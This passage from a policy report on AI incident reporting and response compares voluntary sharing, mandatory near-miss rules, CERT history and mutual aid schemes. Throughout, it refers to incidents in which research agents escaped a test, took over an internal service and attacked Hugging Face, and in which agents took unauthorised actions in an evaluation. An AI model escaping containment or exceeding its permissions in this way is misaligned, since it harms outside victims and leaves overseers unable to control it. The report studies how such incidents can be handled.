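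Events in the summer of 2026 partly tested the agreement. OpenAI and Anthropic had both belonged to it for nearly 16 months when OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face attack, yet Anthropic began its search in response to the public announcement. Anthropic could not have reported its own break-ins earlier because it had not found them. But OpenAI's staff had known about the message board since late May. If OpenAI had warned the other members then, Anthropic might have searched its transcripts two months sooner.

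The agreement also leaves out most of the organisations that an agent might attack, such as Hugging Face and the companies whose systems Claude and Gemini broke into. The Forum plans to admit more frontier developers and to explore sharing with governments. That would help developers learn from one another, but warnings would still have to reach potential victims some other way.

### The AI-ISAC, the coordination group and the Paris Call

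The White House's 2025 AI strategy called for an AI information sharing and analysis center (AI-ISAC), led by the Department of Homeland Security. Similar centers already serve sectors such as water, finance and healthcare. The AI-ISAC would focus on cybersecurity threats linked to AI and give companies and agencies a formal channel for warnings and incident reports. In February 2026 Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, described it as "a pre-decisional memo" and knew of no launch date, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*. The center could not yet pass on reports, and officials were still considering how to divide leadership between government and industry and how to avoid duplicating existing groups.

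A coordination group that the White House announced in July 2026 brings together AI developers and providers of essential services to share information about software flaws that AI systems find, so that they do not duplicate one another's work. Its members include developers of open-source models, whom officials did not name, according to Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). The group could share information about the flaws that OpenAI's agents exploited, but the announcement does not cover how the agents behaved.

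In November 2026 six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, promising to share alerts about serious incidents. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The alerts could be useful because they would cross borders and connect companies with governments, but for now they are only a promise. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* reported that the text sets no deadlines. A signatory could arguably keep the promise by sending a vague warning after three months.

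Companies can also publish reports themselves. *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'* (Wheatley, 2026) describes the framework OpenAI introduced in September for reporting misalignment, meaning AI behaviour that departs from what its developers intended. Anyone can read a published report, including potential victims and companies outside the Forum. But the company decides what to include and when to publish, and it may leave out details that an attacker could use, even if another responder needs them.

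### How much companies should have to report

GovAI wants the law to cover near-misses, as well as incidents during training, testing and internal use. It also recommends independent investigations of serious cases, rules on what data developers must preserve, and follow-up to check that companies have fixed the failures and shared the lessons. The Frontier Model Forum would require reports only for incidents that meet specific thresholds and leave near-misses to voluntary channels. Its members would have to file the reports, so they have an interest in a narrow requirement, though their objections to a broader one may still be valid.

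One argument for collecting near-misses is that severe incidents are rare. In the pooling model, ten firms together meet a particular kind of severe incident about once in two years. If there were ten near-misses for each incident (an invented ratio), the same firms would have five near-misses a year to learn from. Hoefer argues that near-misses can show what nearly fails repeatedly, whereas an accident shows what failed once. But organisations can collect near-misses without learning from them, as NASA's response to the Atlantis flight showed.

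The Forum replies that broad definitions would produce so many reports that officials would miss the important ones. This is a serious problem if the duty covers every oddity. An office with five analysts, each reading four reports a day for 220 days a year, could handle 4,400 reports a year. Companies and researchers were already investigating tens of thousands of cases of problematic behaviour in 2026, and even 20,000 would take the office about four and a half years.

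But a near-miss rule wouldn't have to cover all of those. The October guidance's definition would exclude cases where a model only gave a false answer. A minimum severity score could narrow the rule further, since Shaffer Shane and colleagues counted far fewer cases at a higher threshold. Companies could send a full report on the worst cases and a few lines on the rest.

A precise definition is hard to write, however. The United States passed a law on reporting cyber incidents at critical infrastructure in 2022, but four years later it still lacked a settled definition of a reportable incident, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). The Forum can cite this as a reason to define terms carefully before imposing a duty to report. GovAI's supporters could answer that waiting for a perfect definition may leave officials without reports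 for years, and that a regulator can correct a rough threshold after seeing the first reports.

The Forum also warns against short deadlines that assume a company has already found the root cause. Anthropic's experience supports this warning, since the company withdrew its first diagnosis after six weeks. But a company can report what it has observed before it knows the cause, and the EU code allows for this by having updates follow the first report. After one of OpenAI's agents breached a portal for Australia's Medicare statistics, the company took a month to tell the government. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI later apologised and admitted it should have shared preliminary findings instead of finishing its internal investigation first.

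The hardest objection to answer is that mandatory reporting could discourage voluntary sharing. If a company could incur a reporting duty by telling a competitor about a near-miss, its lawyers would advise it to say less. A rule could reduce this risk by attaching the duty to the event, so that the company owed the same report whether or not it had warned anyone else. Companies would still fear lawsuits. Hoefer points out that a candid account of what engineers knew, and when, is as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. GovAI proposes testing safe harbors as a remedy.

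Both sides think near-misses contain useful information that somebody should collect. They disagree mainly over whether companies will share enough without a legal duty, and the delays of 2026 favour GovAI on that point. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) examines nine safety-critical industries and considers both mandatory thresholds and voluntary channels, and AI could also have both. It treats learning after a report as a separate design problem.

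### From receiving a report to acting on it

According to OpenAI's timeline, responders discovered on July 5 that the agents had taken over an internal service. A broader duty might have required OpenAI to report this, since it would probably have counted as a control incident under the October definition. A 15-day deadline would have given OpenAI until July 20, a week after the attack on Hugging Face ended. With a 72-hour deadline, the report would have been due on July 8, three days before the agents compromised Hugging Face's production systems.

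The report could have prevented the attack only if, within those three days, an official had read it, recognised that agents able to take over one service might soon find another way out, and persuaded OpenAI to keep its tests stopped. OpenAI's own leaders had more information and did not make that connection, so an official who had never seen such an incident would probably have done no better.

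*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes that developers write a "national security case" before releasing a frontier system publicly, setting out claims about the system's safety. Any event that weakened one of those claims would count as an incident. The developer would notify a government agency within 24 hours. The agency could coordinate emergency containment and then investigate the cause.

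This proposal goes further than the existing rules, but it would have missed part of the July incident. OpenAI never meant to release the research prototype that drove the attack, so it would not have needed a national security case for it. The proposal also depends on the agency having people who can contain an AI incident. The Frontier Model Forum says authorities should build response capacity alongside reporting duties and match it to the volume and severity of the incidents they expect.

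US officials have not settled who would provide that capacity. CISA, the civilian agency that normally helps organisations deal with cyberattacks, has no place in the Super Intelligence Force's leadership, and *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) reports that it is absent from the project. More than 400 people attended a federal workshop on AI incidents in May 2026. The resulting report, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), leaves it to future work to clarify how developers, deployers and users should divide responsibilities.

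Even a simple contact point can be missing. When OpenAI finally told the Australian government about the Medicare breach, it wrote to a general public inbox. The Chinese developer Z.ai told the Future of Life Institute that it had a named incident commander, a round-the-clock duty roster and 24-hour contacts at government agencies for particular risks. Such contacts are useful only if the agencies have someone on duty who knows what to do with a call.

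The agencies could refer companies to outside experts instead of employing all the experts themselves. On the reporting form, they could ask whether the company wants help and whether they may pass its contact details and a short description of the incident to experienced responders. A duty officer could then start looking for a suitable responder the same day, without waiting for the root cause or a full report. Michael could add those two questions to the federal system while he is still designing it, but the duty officer would also need a list of people who had agreed to be contacted.

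## Shared response teams and the record of the cybersecurity CERTs

Cybersecurity has had duty officers with lists of this kind since 1988. They work in computer emergency response teams (CERTs), or computer security incident response teams (CSIRTs), each of which helps a defined group of organisations handle security incidents. No other kind of organisation has more experience of the work a shared AI response team would have to do.

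### The Morris worm

On November 2, 1988, a self-copying program began spreading across the internet, then a research network of about 60,000 computers. It reportedly infected up to 6,000 of them, and people later named it the Morris worm after the graduate student who wrote it. The worm also clogged the network people needed to discuss it. A warning from Harvard took 26 hours to reach MIT, three miles away, according to Communications of the ACM's *Computer Security*.

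Researchers at MIT, Berkeley and Utah each worked out parts of how the worm behaved. William Scherlis and Stephen Squires, two computer scientists at the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, helped them check their fixes and pass them on. According to GAO's *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989), most sites had removed the worm after two days, largely thanks to university experts. GAO, which audits the US government for Congress, found that the lack of a central contact had made it harder to spread information, coordinate the work and distribute fixes. As in July 2026, people with the right knowledge had no agreed way to find one another.

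Scherlis and Squires proposed a national team on duty around the clock. On November 14, DARPA's deputy director for research ran into the head of the Software Engineering Institute (SEI), a federally funded research centre at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. They agreed to start the team there, according to Claims Journal (2015). The first CERT, now called the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), was therefore founded 12 days after the worm appeared.

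### How a shared team handles a case

Suppose a university discovered a break-in on one of its servers in 2003 and called CERT/CC's hotline. Staff would open a case, note when the break-in began, how far the intruder got and what the university had done in response, and then decide how urgent the case was. The Software Engineering Institute's *CERT/CC 2003 Annual Report* (2017) lists the team's main concerns as attacks on the network's infrastructure, widespread or automated attacks, and attacks that used new flaws, techniques or tools. A break-in by a familiar method might need only standard advice.

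If the method was unfamiliar, an analyst would search for related cases. Several similar break-ins often meant that intruders had found a flaw in a widely used program. The team had contacts at more than 600 hardware and software developers, and the analyst would use one of them to reach the program's maker. The analyst would also ask other victims, without naming the university, what they had seen. Meanwhile, staff would help the university close the entry point and preserve evidence.

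Once a patch or workaround existed, CERT/CC could publish an advisory telling everyone how to protect themselves. The case could then close, and its lessons would go into a public archive. Some cases had to continue after the advisory. In 2003 the team warned of flaws in the part of Windows that lets a program on one computer use a program on another. Two weeks later it began receiving reports that attackers were scanning for these flaws on a large scale, so it published a second advisory.

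Nearly all of this work happens by phone and email. A *coordinating* team connects victims, vendors and experts, while the victim's own staff make the repairs. Other teams send people to the scene. CERT/CC has done both, but mostly coordinates. Its director, Richard Pethia, told Communications of the ACM that its staff went on site if asked, for example to show how to collect data so it could serve as evidence.

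CERT/CC had less time for each case as its workload grew. In 1995 it handled 2,412 incidents and took 3,428 hotline calls, according to its *CERT Coordination Center Statistics*. In 2003 it handled 137,529 incidents but took fewer than 1,000 calls, and emails per incident had fallen from about 13 to 4. Automated attacks, which produce many near-identical reports, probably explain much of the change. A team serving the ten AI firms in the pooling model would have only about five severe incidents a year, so it could give each one far more attention.

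### National teams, FIRST and ISACs

The founders of the first CERT expected it to be one of many. Scherlis opposed a single team for everyone because "nobody would trust that team sufficiently." In 1990 the existing teams formed the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), through which a team in one country can find its counterpart in another. FIRST had 313 member teams in 68 countries in the mid-2010s. By 2026 it had more than 837 in 115 countries, according to SecurityBrief UK.

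The US government set up a national team, US-CERT, in 2003, modelled on CERT/CC. In the mid-2010s US-CERT had 240 people and a budget of $100 million, while SEI's CERT Division, which includes CERT/CC, had 250 people and $70 million. Both organisations also did a lot of other work, so these budgets do not show what incident response costs. By then, SEI's staff were spending more time on research and training than on emergencies.

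A 2016 EU law required every member state to designate at least one computer security incident response team (CSIRT). It also linked the teams in a CSIRTs network, where they exchange information about cross-border incidents and can ask one another for help. If an AI agent attacked companies in several countries, responders could use this existing network to reach the victims.

An information sharing and analysis center (ISAC) mainly exchanges warnings within one sector, whereas a CSIRT handles incidents. Some ISACs, however, also monitor their members' networks. A bank facing an unfamiliar attack could ask its ISAC whether other banks had seen it and ask a CSIRT how to stop it.

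### Evidence that shared teams help

The most common statistics about these teams measure how busy they are. CERT/CC counted six incidents in 1988 and 137,529 in 2003, then stopped publishing the figure and said it would look for more meaningful measures. A single "incident" could involve one site or thousands. The count more than doubled in 2001. A team member attributed the rise mainly to greater awareness of what counted as an incident, according to Datamation's *Steep Rise in Net Viruses, Software Security Flaws*.

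Howard (1998), in *Security Incidents on the Internet*, reconstructed 4,299 incidents from CERT/CC's files for 1989 to 1995 and estimated that victims had reported at least 96% of all severe incidents to the team. He classed only 25 of the 4,299 as the most severe, or between three and four a year across the whole internet. Those 25 lasted an average of 190 days and involved an average of 164 sites.

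He reasoned that a large incident consists of many separate attacks, any of which may lead to a report. One US defence study found that about one attack in 140 led to a report. At that rate, the chance that nobody reported any attack in an incident of 500 would be (139/140)^500, or about 3%.

This calculation assumes that each victim decides independently whether to report, which would not be true of many AI incidents. OpenAI's agents produced warning signs for weeks in 2026, but one company decided what to do about all of them. A shared AI team would therefore hear about a smaller share of severe incidents than CERT/CC did, unless developers had a duty or a strong reason to report them.

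Even a team that hears about every problem may not be able to help. In 2002 CERT/CC warned of serious flaws in Microsoft's SQL Server, a database program. In January 2003 the Slammer worm used one of them to spread and slowed networks across the internet. Because of the earlier work, a remedy was already available, and anyone who had applied it was safe, but many sites had not. GAO had found the same problem after the Morris worm, when intruders got into computers through a known flaw. At one site the vendor had not supplied the fix, and at another nobody had installed it.

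Recent experience of a similar attack did not guarantee a fast warning either. The ILOVEYOU virus of May 2000 spread by email, as the Melissa virus had a year earlier. According to GAO, ILOVEYOU sent itself to everyone on a victim's email lists, while Melissa sent itself only to the first 50 people. GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2000) reports that the federal government failed to detect ILOVEYOU early and warn its own agencies, most of which were affected. CERT/CC was only one part of the warning system, so the failure was not the team's alone. Still, it suggests that when an attack spreads within hours, responders have little time to apply what they learned from the previous one.

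FIRST's chief executive, Chris Gibson, says that the organisations that recover fastest already have trusted networks. Those networks may speed recovery, but well-run organisations may also be more likely both to join them and to recover quickly. Hospital researchers face the same problem when good hospitals attract more patients. Neither GAO's audits nor Howard's study compared recovery times at similar organisations with and without a shared team's help. The case for these teams therefore rests on examples, such as the SQL Server warning, and on the many organisations that have chosen to set them up.

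CERT/CC also had trouble turning its experience into knowledge that others could use. Organisations reported to it because it kept their identities secret. That secrecy also kept it from releasing details of specific incidents before Howard's study, and outsiders knew about real attacks mainly through anecdotes. The files were also incomplete, with the flaw involved recorded for only 45% of incidents, a tool for 18% and any information about the result for 10%. Staff apparently wrote down what they needed for the current case. A shared AI team could avoid these problems by completing a short directory entry before closing each case and keeping the confidential files separate.

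### Unstable funding and dependence on a few people

Shared teams face a free-rider problem because their work benefits every member, but no member wants to support it alone. Suppose a company spends 20 hours writing up an incident, and its account saves each of nine other companies five hours. The group gains 25 hours, but the company that wrote the account loses 20. Every member would do better by reading the others' accounts and writing none. Paid staff can solve this problem by writing the accounts, but they need funding.

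In the United States that was usually the federal government, and in 2025 relying on it put two important services at risk. The first was the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme, which gives every publicly known software flaw a unique number so that responders who have never met can be sure they are discussing the same flaw. MITRE, a nonprofit research organisation, runs the programme for the government. In April 2025 MITRE warned that its contract was about to expire, as Krebs on Security's *Funding Expires for Key Cyber Vulnerability Database* (2025) reported. CISA extended the $57.8 million contract by 11 months at the last minute, according to The Record's *CISA extends CVE program contract with MITRE* (2025).

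Other organisations began to prepare in case the CVE programme collapsed. Some CVE board members founded a CVE Foundation to explore ways of running the programme without relying on one government. The EU's cybersecurity agency launched its own numbering scheme, and the security firm VulnCheck reserved blocks of CVE numbers. These are sensible precautions, but competing lists could give the same flaw different names, which is the problem CVE exists to prevent.

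The immediate danger has passed. Brumfield (2026), in *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis*, cites sources who say that the programme now has a protected line in CISA's budget instead of competing for leftover money. But the contract is secret, even from the programme's own board. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program*, reported that supporters in Congress planned in June 2026 to write CISA's role in the programme into law.

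Money alone will not make the CVE list reliable. In September CISA published a plan to improve the list's quality, but experts complained that the agency had not released the baseline figures needed to measure any improvement (Starks, 2026, *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program*). By mid-November, more than 100,000 flaws had been disclosed in 2026 (Abdullahi, 2026, *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*).

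The Multi-State ISAC did not recover as well. It had served state and local governments for free for more than 20 years. In March 2025 the federal government announced a $10 million cut, and its support ended altogether on September 30, according to Route Fifty's *Federal funding runs out for cyber info-sharing center* (2025). The Center for Internet Security, the nonprofit that runs the ISAC, spent about $1 million a month of its own money to cover the shortfall and then began charging fees.

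MS-ISAC's membership fell from 18,574 organisations to 5,618 by mid-June 2026, according to Cybersecurity Dive's *MS-ISAC enters uncertain new era after losing federal funding* (2026). Washington State left because of a budget deficit, and nearly 500 local bodies lost access with it. Kentucky left because it decided membership was not worth the price. The lost federal funding came to only about $540 per member, but small towns with no security staff had no budget for membership, and they often had the most to gain from it.

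The Center claims in *Impact of Federal Funding Cuts to the Value of MS-ISAC CTI* that automation and new sources of data have made up for the loss of staff. It has an interest in reassuring members who now pay. Still, Cybersecurity Dive found that data from members' devices had dipped only slightly while membership fell by 70%. Most of those who left may have received warnings but contributed little data. Or many may not yet have been disconnected, since thousands of local governments had neither paid nor cancelled.

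The cuts also made it possible to test whether the service works. Researchers could compare security incidents at local governments in states that left for budgetary reasons with those in similar states that stayed. They would need to count incidents using insurance claims or news of shutdowns, since a town that has left the ISAC may have stopped reporting them. The comparison would be imperfect, because a state with a deficit may also cut its other security spending, but it would be better evidence than any count of warnings sent.

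Shared teams can also depend heavily on a few individuals. Scherlis and Squires coordinated the response to the Morris worm largely through people they knew. SEI's CERT had the same director from 1988 until at least the mid-2010s, which must have helped it build trust but also concentrated that trust in one person. *CISA vulnerability response chief departing agency after nearly six years* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that Lindsey Cerkovnik, who held that role, announced her departure in October 2026. A successor can inherit a contact list, but the people on it may take time to speak as freely to someone new.

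### Carnegie Mellon's AI team and the CoSAI framework

SEI was also the first to apply the model to AI. In August 2023 it launched the AI Security Incident Response Team (AISIRT), which became fully operational that October. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Software Engineering Institute Establishes AI Security Incident Response Team*, the team analyses and responds to threats and security incidents involving AI, and researches better ways to do so. It focuses on AI systems that matter to defence and national security organisations. Its members include AI practitioners, network engineers, database administrators and threat researchers, and it can bring in specialists from universities and companies.

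Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Share Lessons from the World's First AI Security Incident Response Team* (2024) covers a talk by Lauren McIlvenny and Gregory Touhill of SEI on what they had learned after about six months. Their first lesson was that "AI vulnerabilities are cyber vulnerabilities", so existing security processes were a good place to start. But the complexity of AI systems made problems harder to judge and diagnose, and tools for finding flaws were not yet good enough. McIlvenny expected at least 20% of the team's structure to change.

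These are the impressions of two people who ran the team early on, and the article gives no caseload or response times to check them against. The team also started before anyone had to deal with anything like the Hugging Face attack. Its focus on flaws and attackers would have been useful for finding out how OpenAI's agents escaped, but less useful for finding out why they tried, for which OpenAI went to METR and Redwood.

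The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry project under the standards body OASIS Open, has published guidance instead of forming a response team. CoSAI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) adapts the standard stages of incident response to AI. How responders contain an incident depends on how the system is built. They disable an agent's tools and restrict its permissions, reset the memory of a chatbot that remembers past conversations, and quarantine suspect documents if a system draws its answers from a document collection.

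CoSAI tells responders to copy the evidence, including the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), before they do any of this. They then find the cause, return to an earlier version of the model or retrain it, and test the result before putting it back into service. In a sample chart, AI engineers are responsible for taking a model offline, and an incident commander is accountable for the decision. Until the July attack, OpenAI had not begun to settle who could pause a system, so even a simple chart like this could have helped.

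The framework has much less on agents that misbehave without an attacker. It has a category called "Rogue Agentic AI", but the example is an agent that closes a curtain when a user says thanks. Four of its five case studies are attacks that researchers devised, and the fifth is a break-in at the bank Capital One that did not involve an AI model. CoSAI had little else to draw on in October 2025, when few serious AI incidents were public. It could now add the 2026 incidents, starting with the steps that failed.

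CoSAI also encourages organisations to share lessons with the rest of the industry, for example through MITRE's public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) reports that in August 2026 a separate group of more than 120 organisations proposed an exchange for incidents involving agents. Neither a framework nor an exchange gives organisations someone to call during an incident.

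### From software flaws to model behaviour

Much of what a CERT does would work unchanged for AI incidents. A victim still needs a number to call, someone who can keep the incident confidential, and introductions to the companies whose products are involved. Many AI incidents also involve ordinary software flaws, such as those that let OpenAI's agents escape, which CERTs already know how to handle. CERT practices are harder to apply when the problem is the model's own behaviour.

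| Task | Flaw in a program | Behaviour of a model |
|---|---|---|
| Identify | One CVE number and a list of affected versions | Model version, instructions, tools and test environment |
| Reproduce | The same input usually gives the same result | The behaviour may appear in only some runs |
| Repair | The vendor writes a patch and users install it | The developer retrains or withdraws the model |
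| Limit the damage meanwhile | Users switch off or isolate the program | Deployers remove the agent's tools and access |
| Check the repair | Repeat the attack | Repeat the test many times |

Microsoft's incident responders say the traditional method is to replay an attack, find the defect, patch it and show that the attack no longer works. With AI, a prompt that gave a harmful answer may give a harmless one when it is run again. CoSAI advises organisations to save a model's raw outputs because investigators may be unable to recreate them.

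In the UK AI Security Institute's test, agents took unauthorised actions in ten of 122 runs, or about 8%. A responder who ran the test ten times to reproduce behaviour that occurs at that rate would see nothing wrong 43% of the time, and might then tell the victim that there was no problem or that a fix had worked. To be 95% confident that a fix had lowered the rate at all, the responder would need 36 clean runs in a row. A shared team would need the model, a copy of the environment and enough computing power to run these tests, and usually only the developer has all three.

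Japan AISI, the Japanese government's AI safety institute, likewise warns that patching and fixed procedures are not enough for systems whose behaviour changes in use, and recommends putting more effort into detection. Companies that deploy AI can improve detection and cut off an agent's access without the developer's help, but they cannot correct the underlying behaviour of a model that runs on someone else's servers.

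When a model runs only on its developer's servers, the developer can withdraw it from every customer at once. This is a big advantage over the old system, in which Slammer spread because thousands of sites had to install a patch and many didn't. A coordinating team could achieve a great deal by persuading one company to withdraw a model, although customers who rely on it would suddenly lose it. Nobody can recall the copies of models that anyone can download, such as Z.ai's GLM-5.2. A developer can release a safer version, but users have to choose to install it, which is the same problem that GAO identified in 1989.

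### Extending an existing team or founding a new one

The information technology sector's own ISAC, the IT-ISAC, makes the most direct case for using existing organisations. Its *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*, a response to the government's plan for an AI-ISAC, argues that AI is just one of many tools that attackers use. No separate ISAC exists for phishing or malware, and members need to see all the threats they face together. The IT-ISAC already has forums on AI threats, and nothing stops the government from passing it warnings today. The IT-ISAC has an interest in the outcome, because a new centre would compete with it for members and attention, but its argument may still be right.

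The argument works well for criminals who use AI to write phishing emails or find software flaws, but less well for control incidents, which may involve no attacker. A bank's security staff can recognise stolen credentials however the thief got them, but they would not know whether an agent had learned in training to look for ways around its limits.

Putting an AI team inside an existing CERT still has practical advantages. In the pooling model, ten firms would have no severe incident under way 68% of the time, so a separate team would often be idle. Within a larger CERT, its members could handle other incidents and run drills with AI companies between emergencies. They could also use the parent team's contacts, which at SEI included about 800 software developers by the mid-2010s. The parent team would also bring a reputation for keeping secrets, which a new organisation would have to earn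 while handling its first incidents.

The existing team would, however, need to hire people who understand how training shapes a model's behaviour, and agree in advance with each major developer on access to logs, models and test environments. Otherwise it could only coordinate, which would help a victim like Hugging Face find the right company but do little to explain why an agent misbehaved.

The host's funding and nationality also matter. A team financed by one government could lose its funding as suddenly as the Multi-State ISAC did, and some European officials already dislike relying on a US-funded list of flaws. Chinese developers might be even more reluctant to report to a team in Pittsburgh. Fees from AI developers would be more reliable than fees from small towns, but a team with half a dozen paying members might hesitate to criticise one of them. Several national teams, each with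 a few AI specialists and some public money, would be less exposed to these problems. They could find one another through FIRST, as CSIRTs already do.

Such teams would be small. They could share a remedy with any number of victims, but if several companies needed people on site at once, the companies would have to borrow responders from one another or hire them.

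## Mutual aid agreements and response firms on retainer

Electric utilities have a similar staffing problem. No utility can afford to employ enough line crews for the worst hurricane it might face, so utilities outside a storm's path lend crews to those inside it. US utilities have done this for decades under written agreements that AI companies could adapt. An AI company could also pay a response firm to be on call.

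### How utilities lend crews

A US utility that needs help sends a request to its regional mutual assistance group, one of six in the country. The Edison Electric Institute, which represents the country's investor-owned utilities, describes the process in *Understanding the Electric Power Industry's Response and Restoration Process*. The group finds members that can spare line workers, tree trimmers, damage assessors or call centre staff, and helps arrange their travel. When the crews arrive, the host company gives them any safety training they need and an overview of its network.

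Winter Storm Fern covered much of the South and Mid-Atlantic in ice in January 2026 and led to the largest mutual aid effort since Superstorm Sandy in 2012, according to T&D World's *Two Weeks After Fern* (2026). Edison Electric Institute's *Close Industry-Government Coordination Supporting Around-the-Clock Restoration Efforts* (2026) reports that the industry had more than 65,000 workers from at least 44 states ready before the storm. About 90% of affected customers had power again by February 1, according to the institute's *An Historic Restoration Effort* (2026). These figures show that utilities can move many people quickly, but not how much longer the outages would have lasted without borrowed crews.

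Utilities can move this fast partly because they agree on the terms beforehand. Under Edison Electric Institute's *Mutual Assistance Agreement*, any signatory may ask any other for help, but none has to provide it. A company that lends crews alone decides how many people to send and when to call them home. The agreement sets no deadline for arrival, but the borrower covers the lender's costs starting with preparation, so the borrower can ask crews to get ready and wait for instructions.

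The borrower decides what work needs doing and tells the lender's supervisors, who direct their own crews. The crews remain employees of the lender and follow its safety rules, but normally use the borrower's procedures for switching lines off and tagging them, so that nobody turns the power back on while someone is working on a line.

The borrower repays the lender's wages, travel, materials, damaged equipment and a share of its overheads within 60 days of the final invoice. It also covers claims against the lender for injuries or property damage, including those caused by the lender's careless crew, but not those caused by the lender's gross negligence or wilful misconduct. Without this clause, a company that sent help as a favour could have to pay for an accident that happened while it was doing another company's work.

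The utilities' mutual aid agreement has no confidentiality clause. Utilities mostly serve separate areas, and a visiting crew learns little of commercial value from a broken pole. Confidentiality would matter more between AI developers, because they compete for the same customers and a visiting engineer could learn a great deal.

Utilities also have a stronger reason to lend staff than AI firms do, because storms come every year and today's lender may need help next season. In the pooling model, each AI firm has a severe incident only once every two years. A firm that lends staff might wait a long time for help in return, and the people who remember the favour may have left by then.

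### Cyber Mutual Assistance

The utilities have extended mutual aid to cyberattacks. ASIS, an association of security professionals, traces their Cyber Mutual Assistance programme to GridEx, a regular exercise in which the industry practises responding to attacks on the grid. ASIS notes that only about 100 of North America's 3,300 utilities are large investor-owned companies, and the rest have limited cybersecurity staff.

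According to *The ESCC's Cyber Mutual Assistance Program*, from the Electricity Subsector Coordinating Council, a utility joins the program by signing a mutual non-disclosure agreement and naming a coordinator. The coordinator must be a senior employee who understands the company's systems and has authority to request or offer help. In an emergency, a coordinator can call one counterpart or send a request to all of them. Help is voluntary, short-term and mainly advisory, and the utility that receives it reimburses the helper's costs. The *Public Power Cyber Incident Response Playbook* includes a sample non-disclosure agreement, so a small utility's lawyers don't have to write one.

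This programme is a better model for AI than the storm agreement because its helpers work with confidential information. But there is little public evidence that it shortens incidents. Neither the council's 2017 description nor APPA's *What is Cyber Mutual Assistance?* (2026), written after the programme's first ten years, gives the number of emergency requests or their results. (APPA represents utilities owned by towns and other public bodies.) Members may rarely need emergency help, or may not disclose it when they do.

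In the meantime, members also get warnings from one another, briefings, response playbooks and, according to APPA, two in-person meetings a year. The meetings may matter more than they seem to, because a coordinator will find it easier to ask a difficult favour of somebody they have met.

Control Global's *Cyber Mutual Aid for Electric Utilities* argues that the programme does not work, partly because very few people understand the security of control systems, the equipment that runs power plants and substations. A pool of office-network specialists would lack those skills. The article recommends recruiting experts from equipment suppliers, national laboratories and the military. A 2018 Software Engineering Institute workshop also looked for possible sources of aid outside the power sector's workforce. A pool for AI incidents would have the same weakness if its members offered general security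 staff but kept back the few people who had contained a misbehaving agent.

Regulated companies may need permission before they can help one another. In 2021 New York's utility regulator allowed utilities to share assets in the event of a cyberattack. S&P Global (2021) reported that participants would have no duty to request, accept or provide help.

### Sharing equipment and reserving providers

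Some emergencies need equipment more than people. Utilities have several schemes for sharing spare transformers, which can take many months to replace. After the 2011 Fukushima disaster, when a tsunami cut the power that cooled three Japanese reactors, the US nuclear industry set up two national response centres, near Memphis and Phoenix, stocked with portable pumps, generators and hoses. Each centre holds five sets of equipment, so that four are ready while one is in maintenance. The industry plans to get the equipment to any US nuclear plant within 24 hours, and standard fittings let the same pump connect at different plants.

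AI developers could keep a shared emergency kit at much lower cost. It might contain a vetted AI model that will read attack logs without refusing, software that searches transcripts for known warning signs, and a tested procedure for finding every running copy of a model. During an attack, Hugging Face had to find a model that would read the logs. Unlike physical equipment, software can serve every victim at once, although each would need enough computing power to run it. Companies would also need shared standards, such as a common format for agents' logs, or the tools would fail when first used.

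The EU's Cybersecurity Reserve, created by the 2025 Cyber Solidarity Act, pays trusted private firms to reserve staff time for significant and large-scale incidents. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, runs it with €36 million over three years. National cyber authorities and CSIRTs can request help for important organisations in their countries, and the EU can use leftover hours for preparation, such as testing defences.

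An AI company could not call the reserve directly. It would have to persuade its national authority to apply, and the Act allows up to 48 hours for an answer. That is much too slow for the first hours of containment but could work for later tasks, such as finding saved versions of a model, which OpenAI was still doing ten days after it began to stop the July test. The reserve's firms are also cybersecurity specialists, so an agent that misbehaved without hacking anything might fall outside both their contracts and their experience.

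### Aid between countries

Governments agreed on terms for nuclear assistance in 1986, five months after the Chernobyl disaster. Under the Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident or Radiological Emergency, a country can ask another for help directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and must say what kind of help it needs. The other country must promptly say whether it can provide that help and on what terms, but it doesn't have to help.

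The country receiving help directs the work on its own territory. It is normally also responsible for claims arising from the assistance, unless a helper's wilful misconduct caused the harm. Countries can opt out of this responsibility rule. The terms closely resemble those of the utilities, which also protect helpers from most lawsuits without requiring anyone to help.

The convention does not list who has the right skills, so the IAEA also runs a Response and Assistance Network. Countries register in advance what they can offer, such as radiation surveys, medical treatment or a search for lost radioactive material. A similar network for AI incidents could list who has traced stolen credentials, investigated why an agent acted as it did or shut down a model running in several data centres.

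The World Health Organization (WHO) draws on institutions as well as governments through its Global Outbreak Alert and Response Network, set up in 2000. The network connects more than 300 institutions, including laboratories, universities and aid organisations. When a country accepts help, WHO asks members for people with particular skills. WHO pays their travel and living costs, and their employers keep paying their salaries. A similar arrangement would suit AI incidents, because much of the relevant experience is in companies and small research groups.

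Experts can also help without travelling. During the 2003 outbreak of SARS, then a new lung disease, WHO connected 11 laboratories that compared results every day. They confirmed the cause in about a month. Developers facing an unfamiliar agent behaviour could similarly test for it in their own models and compare results, without giving each other access to their systems.

A global AI network would have to include China, which has its own emergency system. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes official guidelines that sort generative AI incidents into four severity levels and divide the response into four phases. The national emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. These arrangements are domestic, but China's national CERT helped write the country's AI safety framework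 and could be a natural contact for a foreign victim of a Chinese model.

### When an AI incident should trigger an international response

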